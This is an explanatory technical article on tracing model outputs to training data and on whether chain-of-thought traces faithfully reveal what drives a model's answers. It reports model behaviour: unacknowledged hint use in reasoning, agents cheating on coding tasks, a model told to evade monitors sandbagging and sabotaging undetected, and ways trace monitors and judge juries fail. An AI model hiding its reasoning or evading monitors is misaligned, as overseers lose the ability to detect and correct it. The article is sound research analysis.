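The gradient of an example's loss is how fast the loss rises as $\theta$ increases. At $\theta = 10$, the five gradients are 8, 6, 4, 2 and −20. The example with value 30 pulls $\theta$ up and the other four pull it down, and the gradients sum to zero. The Hessian, $H$, is the curvature of the average loss, or how fast its gradient changes as $\theta$ increases. Here $H$ is 1, and a larger $H$ would mean that $\theta$ moves less when an example is removed.

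With $n$ examples, removing $z$ changes $\theta$ by approximately

$$\frac{1}{n}\,H^{-1}\,\nabla L(\theta, z) = \frac{1}{5} \times 1 \times (-20) = -4$$

The formula therefore predicts 6, while retraining gives 5. The formula removes the 30's gradient but keeps its contribution to the curvature, so it calculates the change in $\theta$ as if there were still five examples instead of four. With a million examples, this error would be negligible.

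In a language model, $\theta$ stands for millions or billions of parameters. The gradient is then a list with one slope for each parameter, and the Hessian is a square table showing how moving any parameter changes the slope for every other. An investigator also cares about the output rather than the parameters, so the full formula multiplies by the gradient of the output's own loss. For an output $z'$ and a training example $z$, the influence score is

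$$\mathcal{I}(z, z') = \nabla L(\theta, z')^{\top}\, H^{-1}\, \nabla L(\theta, z)$$

Dividing the score by $n$ gives an estimate of how much the output's loss would have risen if the example $z$ had been left out of training. A positive score means $z$ made the output more likely.

The extra step adds its own error because the formula assumes that the output's loss keeps changing at its current slope. Suppose the output is the number 12, which has a loss of 2 and a gradient of −2 at $\theta = 10$. The formula correctly predicts that removing the 30 would raise this loss, but it predicts a rise of 8 when the real rise is 22.5. It also correctly predicts that removing the 2 would lower the loss, but it predicts a drop of 3.2, which is impossible because the loss can't go below zero.

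### Approximating the Hessian

Large networks break the formula's assumptions more seriously. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) explain in *Under the Influence* that the formula requires training to have ended at a true minimum, where the loss curves upwards in every direction. Developers rarely train for that long, and a network's loss is often flat in some directions and curves downwards in others. Since the formula divides by the curvature, a flat direction makes the answer infinite. Researchers usually add a small constant to the Hessian to prevent this, but the result then estimates something other than the effect of removing an example.

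Even retraining the model without a document would not fully establish whether that document caused an output. Two training runs on the same data can produce different models if the data is in a different order, and the effect of one document may be smaller than that difference.

The Hessian is also far too large to compute. The smallest model in Sindlinger and colleagues' experiments has 125 million parameters, so its Hessian would have about 16 quadrillion entries. But leaving the Hessian out altogether can be misleading. Suppose a model has two parameters, one that affects punctuation and one that affects how it writes database queries. The loss curves 100 times more sharply along the punctuation parameter, because nearly every document contains punctuation. The gradient is (1, 1) for the output, (10, 0) for a heavily punctuated novel and (0, 2) for a database tutorial. Without the Hessian,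 the novel scores 10 and the tutorial scores 2. Including the Hessian lowers the novel's score to 0.1 and leaves the tutorial's at 2.

The study compares three ways of dealing with this:

- **Gradient similarity** ignores curvature and measures how closely the two gradients point in the same direction. It is the cheapest method.
- **TrackStar** estimates curvature from the gradients themselves, using their average products over the training examples and the test sentences. Directions in which many texts have large gradients then count for less. This takes an extra pass over the training data.
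- **K-FAC** works on one layer at a time. An example's gradient in a layer is the product of two vectors, the values entering the layer and the error signal coming back from later layers. K-FAC treats these as statistically independent, which lets it replace the layer's part of the Hessian with two much smaller tables. For a layer with 768 inputs and 3,072 outputs, this reduces 5.6 trillion entries to about 10 million.

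In theory, K-FAC comes closest to the true curvature. It also needs an extra pass over the training data.

### A test with known answers

*Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) describes two main ways researchers test attribution methods. One is to check whether the scores predict how a model behaves after retraining on part of the data. The other is to check whether the scores rank known supporting examples first, which is informative only if the model actually learned something from those supposed supporting examples.

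Sindlinger and colleagues tested whether attribution works by retraining models. They trained GPT-2-style models, an early and small transformer design, on between 68 million and 5.6 billion tokens. For each property they wanted to trace, they removed the sentences that had it and trained a second model on the rest. They kept only the test items that the first model got right and the second got wrong. If attribution works, the most influential sentences for those items should be among the ones the researchers removed.

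Four of the properties were points of grammar, which the team tested with pairs of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. The others were facts, such as Warsaw being the capital of Poland. The team counted a fact as learned only if the model ranked the right answer above every alternative in three different phrasings. The table gives the results for the largest models, including one trained on 4.8 billion tokens of Wikipedia.

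| Property | Right and wrong versions | Accuracy with all the data | Accuracy after removal | Items that went from right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflexives | "The boy hurt himself" / "herself" | 75.0% | 49.9% | 354 of 1,000 |
| Words that need a negative | "I'm not playing anymore" / "I'm playing anymore" | 86.0% | 54.0% | 33 of 100 |
| Quantities after "there are" | "There are few cars" / "There are all cars" | 98.1% | 91.3% | 69 of 1,000 |
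| Word order in questions | "Which girls ran?" / "Which ran girls?" | 58.7% | 44.5% | 191 of 1,000 |
| Facts, general corpus | One correct answer among several | 18.8% | 15.1% | 52 of 601 |
| Facts, Wikipedia | One correct answer among several | 20.5% | 17.3% | 261 of 3,221 |

Removing sentences had a large effect on most of the grammar tests but a small one on facts. But on Wikipedia, the second model learned 158 facts that the first had missed. Sindlinger and colleagues suggest that removing one fact can eliminate a tempting wrong answer to another question. A model that has hardly seen the word "Warsaw", for example, is less likely to offer it as the capital of the Czech Republic. However, they trained only one model of each kind and shuffled the data separately, so chance may explain some of the gains and some of the 261 losses.

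For each remaining item, the team ranked training sentences by how much more they influenced the right version than the wrong one:

$$\Delta\mathcal{I}(z) = \mathcal{I}(z, \text{right}) - \mathcal{I}(z, \text{wrong})$$

They did this for a sample of five million sentences, plus the relevant sentences for each fact, and compared the three methods with BM25, a standard keyword search that gives rare words more weight. The next table shows, for the model trained on 5.6 billion tokens, how many of the top ten sentences had the property on average.

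| Property | Gradient similarity | TrackStar | K-FAC | Keyword search (BM25) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflexives | 11.9% | 20.1% | 30.3% | 100% |
| Words that need a negative | 34.5% | 45.2% | 50.9% | Lower than K-FAC |
| Quantities after "there are" | 76.7% | 77.8% | 85.5% | Lower than K-FAC |
| Word order in questions | 37.1% | 15.4% | 50.4% | About the same as K-FAC |

On facts, TrackStar did best and K-FAC came close, but no method exceeded 35% on the general corpus or 26% on Wikipedia. These scores are still far better than chance, since very few of the five million sentences mention any given fact. The paper calls gradient similarity consistently the weakest method, but TrackStar did much worse than gradient similarity on word order in questions.

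Keyword search had an unusual advantage on reflexives because the two versions differ only in a word such as "himself", and the team had chosen which sentences to remove by looking for those words. It had a disadvantage on facts, because comparing "Paris is in France" with "Paris is in Germany" leaves only "France" to search for. It did much better when the team ranked sentences by the correct version alone. Sindlinger and colleagues also cite earlier work by Chang and colleagues, who developed TrackStar and found that keyword search beat it at finding sentences that state a fact.

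The influential sentences without the property were mostly relevant in some other way. For example, "The boy hurt his knee" contains no reflexive but could help a model learn "the boy hurt himself". In the Wikipedia model, 66% of K-FAC's top ten results for a fact mentioned only one of the fact's two entities, and 19% mentioned both. Rescaling every gradient to the same length also caused a problem, because it gives a single mention more weight in a very short text. About 22% of the top ten results were fragments without a full verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23."

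The amount of training data made little difference to these results, except on reflexives, where the methods did better with smaller training sets. But the models are tiny by current standards. The paper cites an earlier study of models with 7 and 35 billion parameters, in which the documents supporting a fact were among the 500 most influential only 30 to 55% of the time.

For the bank, the most useful lesson may be to compare right and wrong versions. Ranking sentences by the right version alone worked much worse on reflexives and words that need a negative. The bank already has such a pair, the placeholder and the quotation mark, so it can look for training examples that favoured one over the other rather than examples that taught the model to write database queries in general.

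### Different methods, different culprits

If several attribution methods picked the same training documents, an investigator could trust the result more. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compared twelve methods on seven open-weight models, each fine-tuned for five tasks. The methods belong to four families, which compare examples by their gradients, the model's internal states, vectors from a separate text-embedding model, or shared words.

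Methods from different families mostly disagreed. The rankings from gradients and from text embeddings were almost uncorrelated. In another test, Schoenegger and Roth drew random pairs of training examples and used one method's scores to predict which of the two another method would rank higher. Accuracy, which would be 50% by guessing, was consistently above 75% only when both methods came from the same family. Across families, it exceeded 65% only between methods based on shared words and those based on text embeddings. These patterns changed little from one model to another.

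Within the gradient family, the predictions were accurate even where the overall rankings were almost uncorrelated. Schoenegger and Roth take this to mean that methods can agree on individual comparisons without agreeing on the full ranking. But a standard rank correlation counts the pairs on which two rankings agree, so the two results should match. A more likely explanation is that the prediction test can learn to reverse a method's scores, so two exactly opposite rankings would count as perfectly predictable. For some outputs, one method may therefore rank highest the examples that another ranks lowest.

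The comparison doesn't show which family of methods is right, but reading the results suggested why they differ. Keyword search often matched boilerplate instructions that many prompts shared, while gradients and text embeddings grouped examples with a similar structure or type of answer. Schoenegger and Roth warn that someone acting in bad faith could choose whichever method supports the claim they want to make. A company that accepts a vendor's attribution report should therefore ask which methods the vendor tried and whether it chose one before seeing the results.

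### Following the training run

Influence functions use only the finished model, so they can't take account of when it saw an example. Trajectory methods follow the training run instead. They estimate what would have happened if the developer had left an example out of one training step and repeated every later step as before. In the simplest version, with $\eta_t$ as the step size and $H_t$ as the Hessian at step $t$, leaving out an example at step $s$ changes the loss of the output by about

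$$\eta_s\,\nabla L(\theta_T, z')^{\top}\left[\prod_{t=s+1}^{T-1}(I - \eta_t H_t)\right]\nabla L(\theta_s, z)$$

The right-hand gradient is the push the example gave at the time, and the product in brackets is how later training changed that push. With a step size of 0.1 and a curvature of 1, each later step keeps 90% of the effect, so 12% is left after 20 steps. With a curvature of 0.01, 98% is left after the same 20 steps. The effect of an early example therefore lasts mainly in directions where the loss is nearly flat.

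*How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) sorts the errors of these methods into three kinds: mismatches between the formula and the real training procedure, approximations in the formula, and rounding by the computer. The rounding errors were relatively small.

The main mismatch is in the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into parameter changes. The formula above assumes plain gradient descent, but most developers now use AdamW, which keeps running averages of past gradients and adjusts the step for each parameter. Leaving out one example changes those averages, which affects later steps. Deng and colleagues derived a version of the formula for AdamW and compared both versions with actual retraining. The table shows how well each version's ranking matched the ranking from retraining, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship.

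| Model and training data | Learning rate | Plain formula | AdamW formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small image classifier, handwritten digits | 0.001 | 0.015 | 0.090 |
| | 0.00001 | 0.526 | 0.791 |
| GPT-2, Wikipedia text | 0.0001 | 0.372 | 0.734 |
| | 0.00001 | 0.480 | 0.842 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, instruction examples | 0.000006 | 0.156 | 0.276 |
| | 0.0000005 | 0.330 | 0.665 |

The largest relative improvement, 500%, is from 0.015 to 0.090, which is still nearly useless. The improvement for GPT-2 matters much more.

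Most of the remaining error comes from treating each training step as linear. This error grows with the learning rate, which sets the size of the steps, and with the number of steps after the example, so estimates are most reliable for examples near the end of training. The method therefore suits a company investigating its own short fine-tuning run better than one trying to trace a behaviour to early pretraining. The company must also have kept the order of the data, the learning rates and enough information to reconstruct the model at each step.

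### Training the model on its own output

Another approach is to train the model a little on the output and see which training passages it then predicts differently. This can replace measuring how each passage affected the output because the Hessian in the influence formula is symmetric, so swapping the output and the training example leaves the score unchanged.

*Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues, 2026) introduces DABGO, a method that trains two copies of the model for ten steps each, one to make the output more likely and the other to make it less likely. It then measures each copy's loss on every training passage and ranks the passages by the size of the difference between the two losses. This avoids computing a gradient for every training passage each time someone investigates an output.

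To test DABGO, the team trained the original model for one step on each method's top-ranked passages and measured how much the output's probability changed. With ten passages from a Wikipedia-based corpus, the average change was 78% for DABGO, 57% for keyword search and 9% for TrackStar, which did no better than random passages. On literary texts, where style mattered more than facts, the average change was 355% for DABGO, 103% for keyword search, 56% for TrackStar and 50% for random passages.

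This test resembles the way DABGO chooses passages, since both measure how strongly the output and a passage respond to a few training steps. Retraining from scratch without the top passages is better evidence. It raised the output's loss more with DABGO's choices than with the other methods' choices, but the team tried it on only four outputs. The TrackStar figures also come from a simplified version that didn't adjust for the queries.

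DABGO ranks passages by the size of the change and ignores its direction, so its top passage may have made the output less likely. An investigator would have to check the direction separately. The method also needs two passes over the whole training corpus for each output, which Berdoz and colleagues consider impractical for the largest models.

### Effects that belong to groups

All these methods score examples individually, but many effects come from several examples together. Suppose the list of numbers contained 30 twice, which would make the mean 13.3. Removing one copy lowers the mean by 3.3, and removing both lowers it by 8.3, more than twice as much.

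The vulnerable file server with 1,756 copies on GitHub is probably an extreme case. Each copy's true effect is close to zero, even though the copies together may be the whole reason a model writes the vulnerable line. Two kinds of document can also have an effect only in combination. For example, one might train a model to associate a name with hostility, and the other to write worse code for people it treats as hostile.

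Influence functions estimate the effect of a group of training examples by adding up the examples' individual scores. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026) points out that this follows from the linear approximation, and that the effects of actual retraining don't add up this way. The paper develops a formula that includes interactions between examples, but someone still has to choose which groups to test because there are far too many to try them all.

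Scoring the wrong unit of text can cause similar problems. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which Coalson and colleagues traced toxic outputs to training documents. Removing the highest-scoring 10% of documents reduced toxicity by at most 10%. Removing half of them reduced it by 33%, but also made the model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text. The document scores did not separate toxic passages from common function words and stray tokens in harmless text. When the researchers scored individual tokens instead and suppressed the worst 2% during training, toxicity fell by a factor of four to ten.

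### Why attribution can still be useful

Someone debugging a model by looking for 66 bad examples among 10,000 needs a ranking that puts many of them near the top, but doesn't need exact scores. Kachler, Sileo and Denis (2026), in *Influcoder*, ran such a test with toxic examples and a model with 1 billion parameters. On a measure of ranking quality where 1 is perfect and random order would score about 0.007, keyword search scored 0.29 and a gradient method called LESS scored 0.66.

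LESS took 80 minutes. Kachler and colleagues trained a small model to imitate gradient scores. It scored 0.65 in two minutes, after four minutes of preparation, but its accuracy drops sharply on data unlike its training examples. Plain gradient similarity scored 0.63, while DataInf, which uses an approximate Hessian, scored only 0.15, so a poor approximation can apparently be worse than none. A company could use the same approach to look for vulnerable code in its fine-tuning data, although the study tested only toxicity and facts.

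Some direct evidence also suggests that high scores reflect real effects. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) tested 15 grammatical constructions. Among training sentences that didn't directly contain the construction being tested, removing those scored as most influential lowered accuracy more than removing the same number of random sentences. This check took about 5,700 hours of processor time, even though the training sets had no more than about 100 million tokens.

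Results from fine-tuning are less encouraging. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, used influence functions to find the examples that most affected whether a model declines to answer unanswerable questions. They changed 2.5% of the fine-tuning data for four models. Deleting the chosen examples or doubling their weight had weak, inconsistent effects, and sometimes moved the behaviour in the wrong direction. Rewriting the answers in the same examples had a much larger effect, which was also larger than that of rewriting random examples.

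This is useful for repairing a model, because a company could rewrite the vulnerable answers in its fine-tuning data and leave the questions unchanged. But it is weak evidence about what caused the model's behaviour. If deleting an example has little effect, its original answer probably contributed little to the behaviour, even if a replacement answer would have a large effect.

Matlin and colleagues argue that attribution is mainly valuable for explanation. A list of influential documents applies to one model, but if an investigator can work out what those documents have in common, other developers can test that explanation on new data. Matlin and colleagues add that attribution must outperform methods that need less computation, after accounting for the computation it uses itself.

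### What an investigator of DeepSeek-R1 would need

CrowdStrike couldn't establish why DeepSeek-R1 wrote vulnerable code more often when a prompt mentioned Tibet. R1's training data is not public, so outsiders can't apply any of these methods to it. DeepSeek could, if it kept the data and suitable records.

The investigator would first have to choose the right quantity to explain. Tutorials with unsafe code make vulnerable answers more likely whatever the prompt mentions, so they would dominate an ordinary ranking without explaining the difference. A better target is how much the Tibet wording shifts the odds towards the unsafe version of the same code:

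$$\phi = \log\frac{p(\text{unsafe} \mid \text{Tibet})}{p(\text{safe} \mid \text{Tibet})} - \log\frac{p(\text{unsafe} \mid \text{neutral})}{p(\text{safe} \mid \text{neutral})}$$

The influence formula works for any smooth function of the parameters, so the investigator can replace the gradient of the output's loss with the gradient of $\phi$.

Matlin and colleagues separate five questions about attribution, each of which needs its own evidence. Applied to this case, they might look like this.

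| Question | What the investigator would need |
|---|---|
| Which data contributed? | The training data, the weights from before and after each training stage, and scores from more than one family of methods |
| What do those examples have in common? | People to read them and compare explanations, such as insecure code, political refusals or poor writing about unfamiliar places |
| Does the explanation predict anything new? | Predictions about other place names and coding tasks, written down before testing |
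| Does changing the data change the behaviour? | Models retrained without the suspect group, and others retrained without a random group of the same size |
| How did the data change the computation? | A separate study of the model's internal workings |

Training data can pass a safety screen and still harm a model, so the investigator shouldn't rule out a group of documents just because each document looks harmless.

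Retraining provides the strongest evidence about the cause, but repeating all of R1's training would take an enormous amount of computation. If the investigator suspects the political training, it would take less to start from the model as it was just before that stage and repeat the training from there, with and without the suspect examples. The investigator would need to train each version several times, because a single pair of models could differ by chance. An 80% chance of detecting a rise from 19% to 27% in vulnerable answers would also require about 400 independent responses from each version.

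Reinforcement learning complicates this further because the model learns from text it generates. Removing a group of documents from an earlier training stage would change that text, so the investigator would have to let each version of the model generate its own.

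## Whether a model's stated reasoning explains its answer

Few security teams have the data or computing power to trace an output back through a model's training. Reading the model's reasoning trace is much easier. Suppose the trace behind the bank's unsafe query includes the sentence "The rest of this file joins strings, so I'll match it." The model generated that sentence too, and it may not describe what led to the quotation mark.

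### Visible, faithful and monitorable

A trace is visible if an observer can read it, and faithful if it reflects the computation that produced the answer. A behaviour is monitorable by an observer, such as an analyst or another model, if that observer can detect it from the available material. Each property can be present without the others.

| Property present | Example from the bank |
|---|---|
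| Visibility only | The bank can read the trace, which discusses table names and never mentions the old unsafe function that tipped the balance. Nobody could tell from it that the function mattered. |
| Faithfulness only | The trace correctly identifies the old function as the reason, but the provider withholds it. The bank sees only the query and can't tell what influenced it. |
| Monitorability only | The provider withholds the trace, which gives the wrong reason anyway. A scanner still detects the unsafe query from the code. |

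*Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) gives a real example of the third case. GPT-5.4 had to tell whether a professor's supposed opinion had changed another model's answer. It was right in all 22 cases, but so was a simple rule that looked only at the final answer. The behaviour was easy to detect, but its being easy to detect provided no evidence about whether the trace was faithful.

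Faithfulness has several parts too. Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, set three requirements for a trace $C$ that comes between a prompt $P$ and an answer $A$:

- **Sufficiency:** the trace contains enough to predict the answer, so the remaining uncertainty $H(A \mid C)$ is low.
- **Completeness:** for someone who has read the trace, the prompt adds almost nothing about the answer, so $I(P; A \mid C) \approx 0$.
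- **Necessity:** changing the trace would change the answer.

A reasoning trace that recommends a placeholder because of SQL injection is sufficient to predict that the model will write one. The trace isn't necessary if the model would have written the placeholder without it.

### The hint test

The most common test of faithfulness looks for failures of completeness. It has four steps:

1. Ask the model a question and record its answer.
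2. Ask again with a hint that points to a particular wrong answer, such as a note that an expert favours it.
3. If the model switches to that answer, check whether its reasoning acknowledges the hint.
4. Divide the number of acknowledged switches by the total number of switches.

A security team could do the same with alerts by taking one that its model escalates, adding the sentence "The day shift checked this machine and found nothing", and seeing whether the model now closes it. If the model closes the alert but the trace discusses only the lack of failed logins, a reader of the trace would miss the real reason.

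*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) summarises the early results. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues found that cues like these changed models' answers without appearing in the stated reasoning. In 2025, Anthropic researchers found that when a hint changed a model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint only 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time.

Young then tested 12 open-weight models, several released in late 2025 or early 2026, on 498 multiple-choice questions with six kinds of hint. The models switched to the hinted answer 10,276 times. Their reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases, as judged by Claude Sonnet 4. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and larger models did not reliably acknowledge the hint more often.

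Young also scored the cases with keyword rules and used a panel of three other models when no keyword matched. The table leaves out the sixth hint, which only changed the order of the options.

| What the hint told the model | Acknowledged, by the judge model | Acknowledged, by keywords and panel |
|---|---|---|
| It had chosen this answer before | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor favoured this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
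| Tags in the question's data gave this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The grading system expected this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| A stolen answer key gave this answer | 79.4% | 88.4% |

Depending on the scoring method, the models appeared either to conceal their use of the professor hint fairly often or to disclose it almost every time. The difference probably arises because the keyword rules accept any mention of the professor, while the judge had to decide whether the reasoning depended on the hint. A trace that mentions the professor's view, contains a plan to solve the problem independently and then reaches the professor's answer would pass the keyword test but could fail the judge's.

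Comparisons between studies are just as unreliable. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's test, nearly twice its 2025 result. But Young's hints were more explicit, the scoring was different and the hosted model may have changed, so the higher score does not establish that reasoning traces became more faithful in a year.

Young ran each question once with each hint, so some of the switches may have been chance, and a trace can't acknowledge an influence that wasn't there. Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, allow for this by running each prompt many times. If an answer appears with probability $p_1$ when the cue is present and $p_0$ when it is absent, the cue must have influenced at least this share of the answers:

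$$R = \frac{p_1 - p_0}{p_1}$$

Suppose the bank's model writes an unsafe query 25% of the time when the old function is in the file and 5% of the time when it isn't. Then $R$ is 0.20/0.25, or 80%. If only 20% of the traces behind unsafe queries mention the function, those traces reveal at most a quarter of the influence they should. This figure applies to the traces as a group, because nobody can tell which of the unsafe queries the model would have written anyway.

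### Judging a vulnerability analysis

Li and colleagues ran a test that was closer to security work than multiple-choice questions are. They gave a 14-billion-parameter model from DeepSeek 200 code-analysis tasks covering injection, memory errors and use-after-free flaws, where a program keeps using memory it has already released. The model had to decide whether each piece of code was vulnerable, to what, and whether an attacker could exploit it.

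Li and colleagues first looked for signs of the stated reasoning inside the model. They fed each analysis back into the model and trained probes (simple classifiers) on its activations to detect whether the text identified a vulnerability, traced data flow or assessed exploitability. The probes scored between 0.84 and 0.98, where guessing would score 0.5.

A classifier that saw only the words did about as well as the probes, so the probe result is not strong evidence of faithfulness. The model was reading the analysis when its activations were recorded, so they would reflect the content whether or not that content had shaped the verdict. In 170 of the 200 cases, the software had also discarded the reasoning trace and kept the explanation that followed it, so the probes mostly measured the explanation instead of the reasoning.

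The probe for identifying a vulnerability corresponds to a direction in the model's activations. The team then held the activations at their average value along this direction while the model analysed 59 pieces of code. The software could compare verdicts in only 36 cases, and at least 15 of these verdicts changed, compared with 5 to 11 for each of five random directions. This result narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.051). The intervention also removed the statement identifying a vulnerability from 13 of the 27 analyses that had contained one (p = 0.034). Neither p-value is corrected for multiple tests.

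This is modest evidence that the direction affects the verdict. It doesn't establish that the trace describes how the model reached that verdict, because the direction could influence the trace and the verdict separately.

The last part of the study examined monitorability using a jury of GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-4.1. The jurors received the code, the reasoning trace, the final answer and a reference answer, and voted on whether each analysis was correct, partially correct or incorrect. On 59 new cases, the jury agreed with the human label 42% of the time. Labelling every analysis correct would have scored 53%. The jury also scored below this baseline on analyses from two larger models. Across all three models, it labelled only 4 of the 34 incorrect analyses as incorrect and called 27 partially correct.

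The 42% is probably lower than a team would see in practice, because Li and colleagues deliberately included many cases that were difficult for the monitor. The jury's labels were also more informative than its overall score suggests. In the combined published results for the three models, 58 of the 68 analyses that the jury labelled fully correct were fully correct (85%), compared with 102 of all 171 (60%). A team that used only the analyses with that label would avoid many of the mistakes, but would also set aside 44 correct analyses.

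A mixed jury that included Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro was better at separating correct analyses from the rest. Its accuracy was 71%, against a baseline of 53%, although Gemini returned usable votes in only 15 of the 59 cases. Li and colleagues expect newer models to do better.

### An overflow that cannot happen

One of the jury's mistakes involved code written in C, where a null character marks the end of a string. The code measured a string with `strlen`, reserved enough memory for two copies and one null, and filled that memory with `strcpy` and `strcat`. The model's analysis claimed that a null character in the middle of the string would make `strlen` return too small a number, so the copies would overflow the memory.

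Suppose the string contains `ab`, a null, and then `cdef`. `strlen` stops at the null and returns 2, so the program reserves 2 × 2 + 1 = 5 bytes. `strcpy` also stops at the null, so it copies only `ab` and the null. `strcat` replaces that null with a second `ab` and a new null. The result takes exactly 5 bytes, `abab` and a null. The program never copies `cdef` because all three functions stop at the first null.

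All three jurors accepted the analysis, while both human reviewers rejected it. The jurors had to assess whether a vulnerability existed, what type it was and whether an attacker could exploit it, but not whether the claimed mechanism was possible. This may be why they missed the mistake.

If the model's verdict did depend on this false assumption about `strlen`, the trace was faithful and the analysis was still wrong. A team that asked for longer or more faithful reasoning would be fixing the wrong part of the system, because the weakness was in the reviewer.

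### When a safe draft leads to an unsafe answer

Reading a trace to predict whether an answer is safe only works if the answer follows from the trace. One sampled answer is a poor test of this, because the same trace can lead to different answers. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh et al., 2025) instead calculates bounds on the probability that a model's answer meets a rule. The rule can be any program that always gives the same yes or no for the same finished answer.

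The probability of a complete answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. BEAVER starts with an empty answer, gets the probability of each possible next token, and keeps extending whichever unfinished answer is most likely. When an answer is finished, BEAVER checks it against the rule. At any point, the probability $P$ of meeting the rule must satisfy

$$\sum_{\text{passed}} \mu(s) \;\le\; P \;\le\; 1 - \sum_{\text{failed}} \mu(s)$$

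where $\mu(s)$ is the probability of the finished answer $s$. Take the bank's query, where the placeholder has a probability of 0.75 and the quotation mark 0.25. Suppose BEAVER has found finished answers with a total probability of 0.60 that pass and others with a total of 0.20 that fail. The chance of a safe answer is then between 0.60 and 0.80, whatever the remaining answers turn out to be. Wadhwa and colleagues certify a prompt as risky when the upper limit is below 0.9, which means that the model breaks the rule more than 10% of the time. The bank's prompt would already count as risky, with a fifth of the probability still unexplored.

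The test of reasoning traces used 50 traces for each of ten coding prompts, sampled from two open-weight models. Each trace was kept fixed while BEAVER ran on the answers that could follow it, using as its rule a detector that searches C and C++ code for known insecure patterns.

| | R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Traces whose draft code passed the detector | 49 of 500 | 164 of 500 |
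| Of these, traces followed by an answer certified risky | 11 (22%) | 80 (49%) |
| Other traces followed by an answer certified risky | 219 of 451 (49%) | 285 of 336 (85%) |

A reviewer who approved the draft code in the trace would therefore often have approved an insecure answer. In the cases that Wadhwa and colleagues inspected, the draft passed because it stopped just before the insecure line, which the answer then added. These traces failed to reveal the risk but didn't contradict the answer, so the models hadn't necessarily abandoned a secure plan.

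The percentages shouldn't be applied to ordinary requests either. Each prompt ended just before a line known to be insecure in the original code, and came with instructions designed to provoke unsafe output. There were only ten prompts, and answers were limited to 32 tokens.

The results also give some reason to read traces. Risky answers were less common after a safe draft than after other traces, although differences between the ten prompts may partly explain this. For nine of the ten prompts with the first model, some traces led to answers certified risky and others to answers certified safe. Only the trace differed, so it must have affected the answer, which is better evidence of necessity than a hint test can provide.

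BEAVER needs the model's probabilities for every next token, so it works on open-weight models and for developers testing their own models, but a bank that uses a hosted model can't run it.

### The case for reading the reasoning anyway

Many researchers think that traces are useful despite these failures. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), whose authors include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, calls monitoring traces "a new and fragile opportunity" for safety. Emmons and colleagues, as described by Bürger and colleagues, argue that because models can often answer hint-test questions without written reasoning, the trace can be a justification for an answer the model has already computed. But if a task is too hard for the model to do without writing out the steps, they argue, the trace has to contain some of the reasoning that produces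 the answer.

Monitoring also doesn't require full faithfulness. A monitor that looks for an agent tampering with a test needs only one revealing sentence in the trace. Bürger and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Baker and colleagues in which monitors that read models' traces reliably caught them cheating on coding tasks. OpenAI has said that its trace monitoring would probably have caught the agents that broke into Hugging Face if it had been running at the time.

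Bürger and colleagues tested the argument about hard tasks. They kept only diagnosis problems that the model answered correctly less than 1% of the time without written reasoning, so the reasoning can't have been a justification for an answer the model already had. Even so, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct answers and another clinical attribute at least 24%, and the written reasoning almost never mentioned either influence.

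They explain this by distinguishing the reasoning needed for the task from the reasoning needed for the influence. A model may have to write out a conversion of laboratory values but be able to take the patient's sex into account in a single step, without mentioning it. They expect traces to become reliable when the influence takes many consecutive steps to process, though they have not yet shown this. If they are right, a trace is much more likely to reveal an agent's plan to get around a firewall than to reveal that an old function made the model slightly more likely to write a quotation mark. Security teams would then have good reason to monitor agents' traces, but little reason to accept a trace as the explanation of one line of code.

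Newer models may weaken the argument, because they can do more without writing out their reasoning. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) quotes OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra, which describes the set of tasks the model can complete without a reasoning trace as "greatly expanded". OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra is less likely to include incriminating information in its trace and better at controlling what the trace contains. When OpenAI told it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform on tests without being detected, and it sometimes carried out sabotage tasks undetected.

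OpenAI adds that these results come largely from tests in which it instructed the model to evade monitors. It also reports that it found no sign of messages hidden in ordinary-looking text and that Astra breaks security restrictions less often than Sol overall. A model can therefore behave better while being harder to monitor. Davies and Bearman report that Google DeepMind also describes Gemini 4 Argon as harder to monitor than its past models, although Argon's traces remain legible and informative. Anthropic still finds unfaithful reasoning in internal tests, but less of it in more powerful models.

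### When the provider shows only a summary

Almost all of this evidence comes from raw traces, which most customers of hosted models can't see. The raw trace and the answer can differ greatly. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) searched both the trace and the answer for words related to the hint in 10,506 cases where a model had given the hinted wrong answer.

| Where the words appeared | Share of cases |
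|---|---|
| In the reasoning and the answer | 32.4% |
| Only in the reasoning | 55.4% |
| Only in the answer | 0.5% |
| In neither | 11.8% |

Someone who read only the answers would have missed more than half of the cases. OpenAI's open-weight model, GPT-OSS-120B, is an extreme example, since the listed words appeared in its reasoning in 93% of cases and never in its answers. The figures are approximate because the list included common words such as "source" and "evaluation", which can appear in a long trace for other reasons, and because the search would miss a paraphrase.

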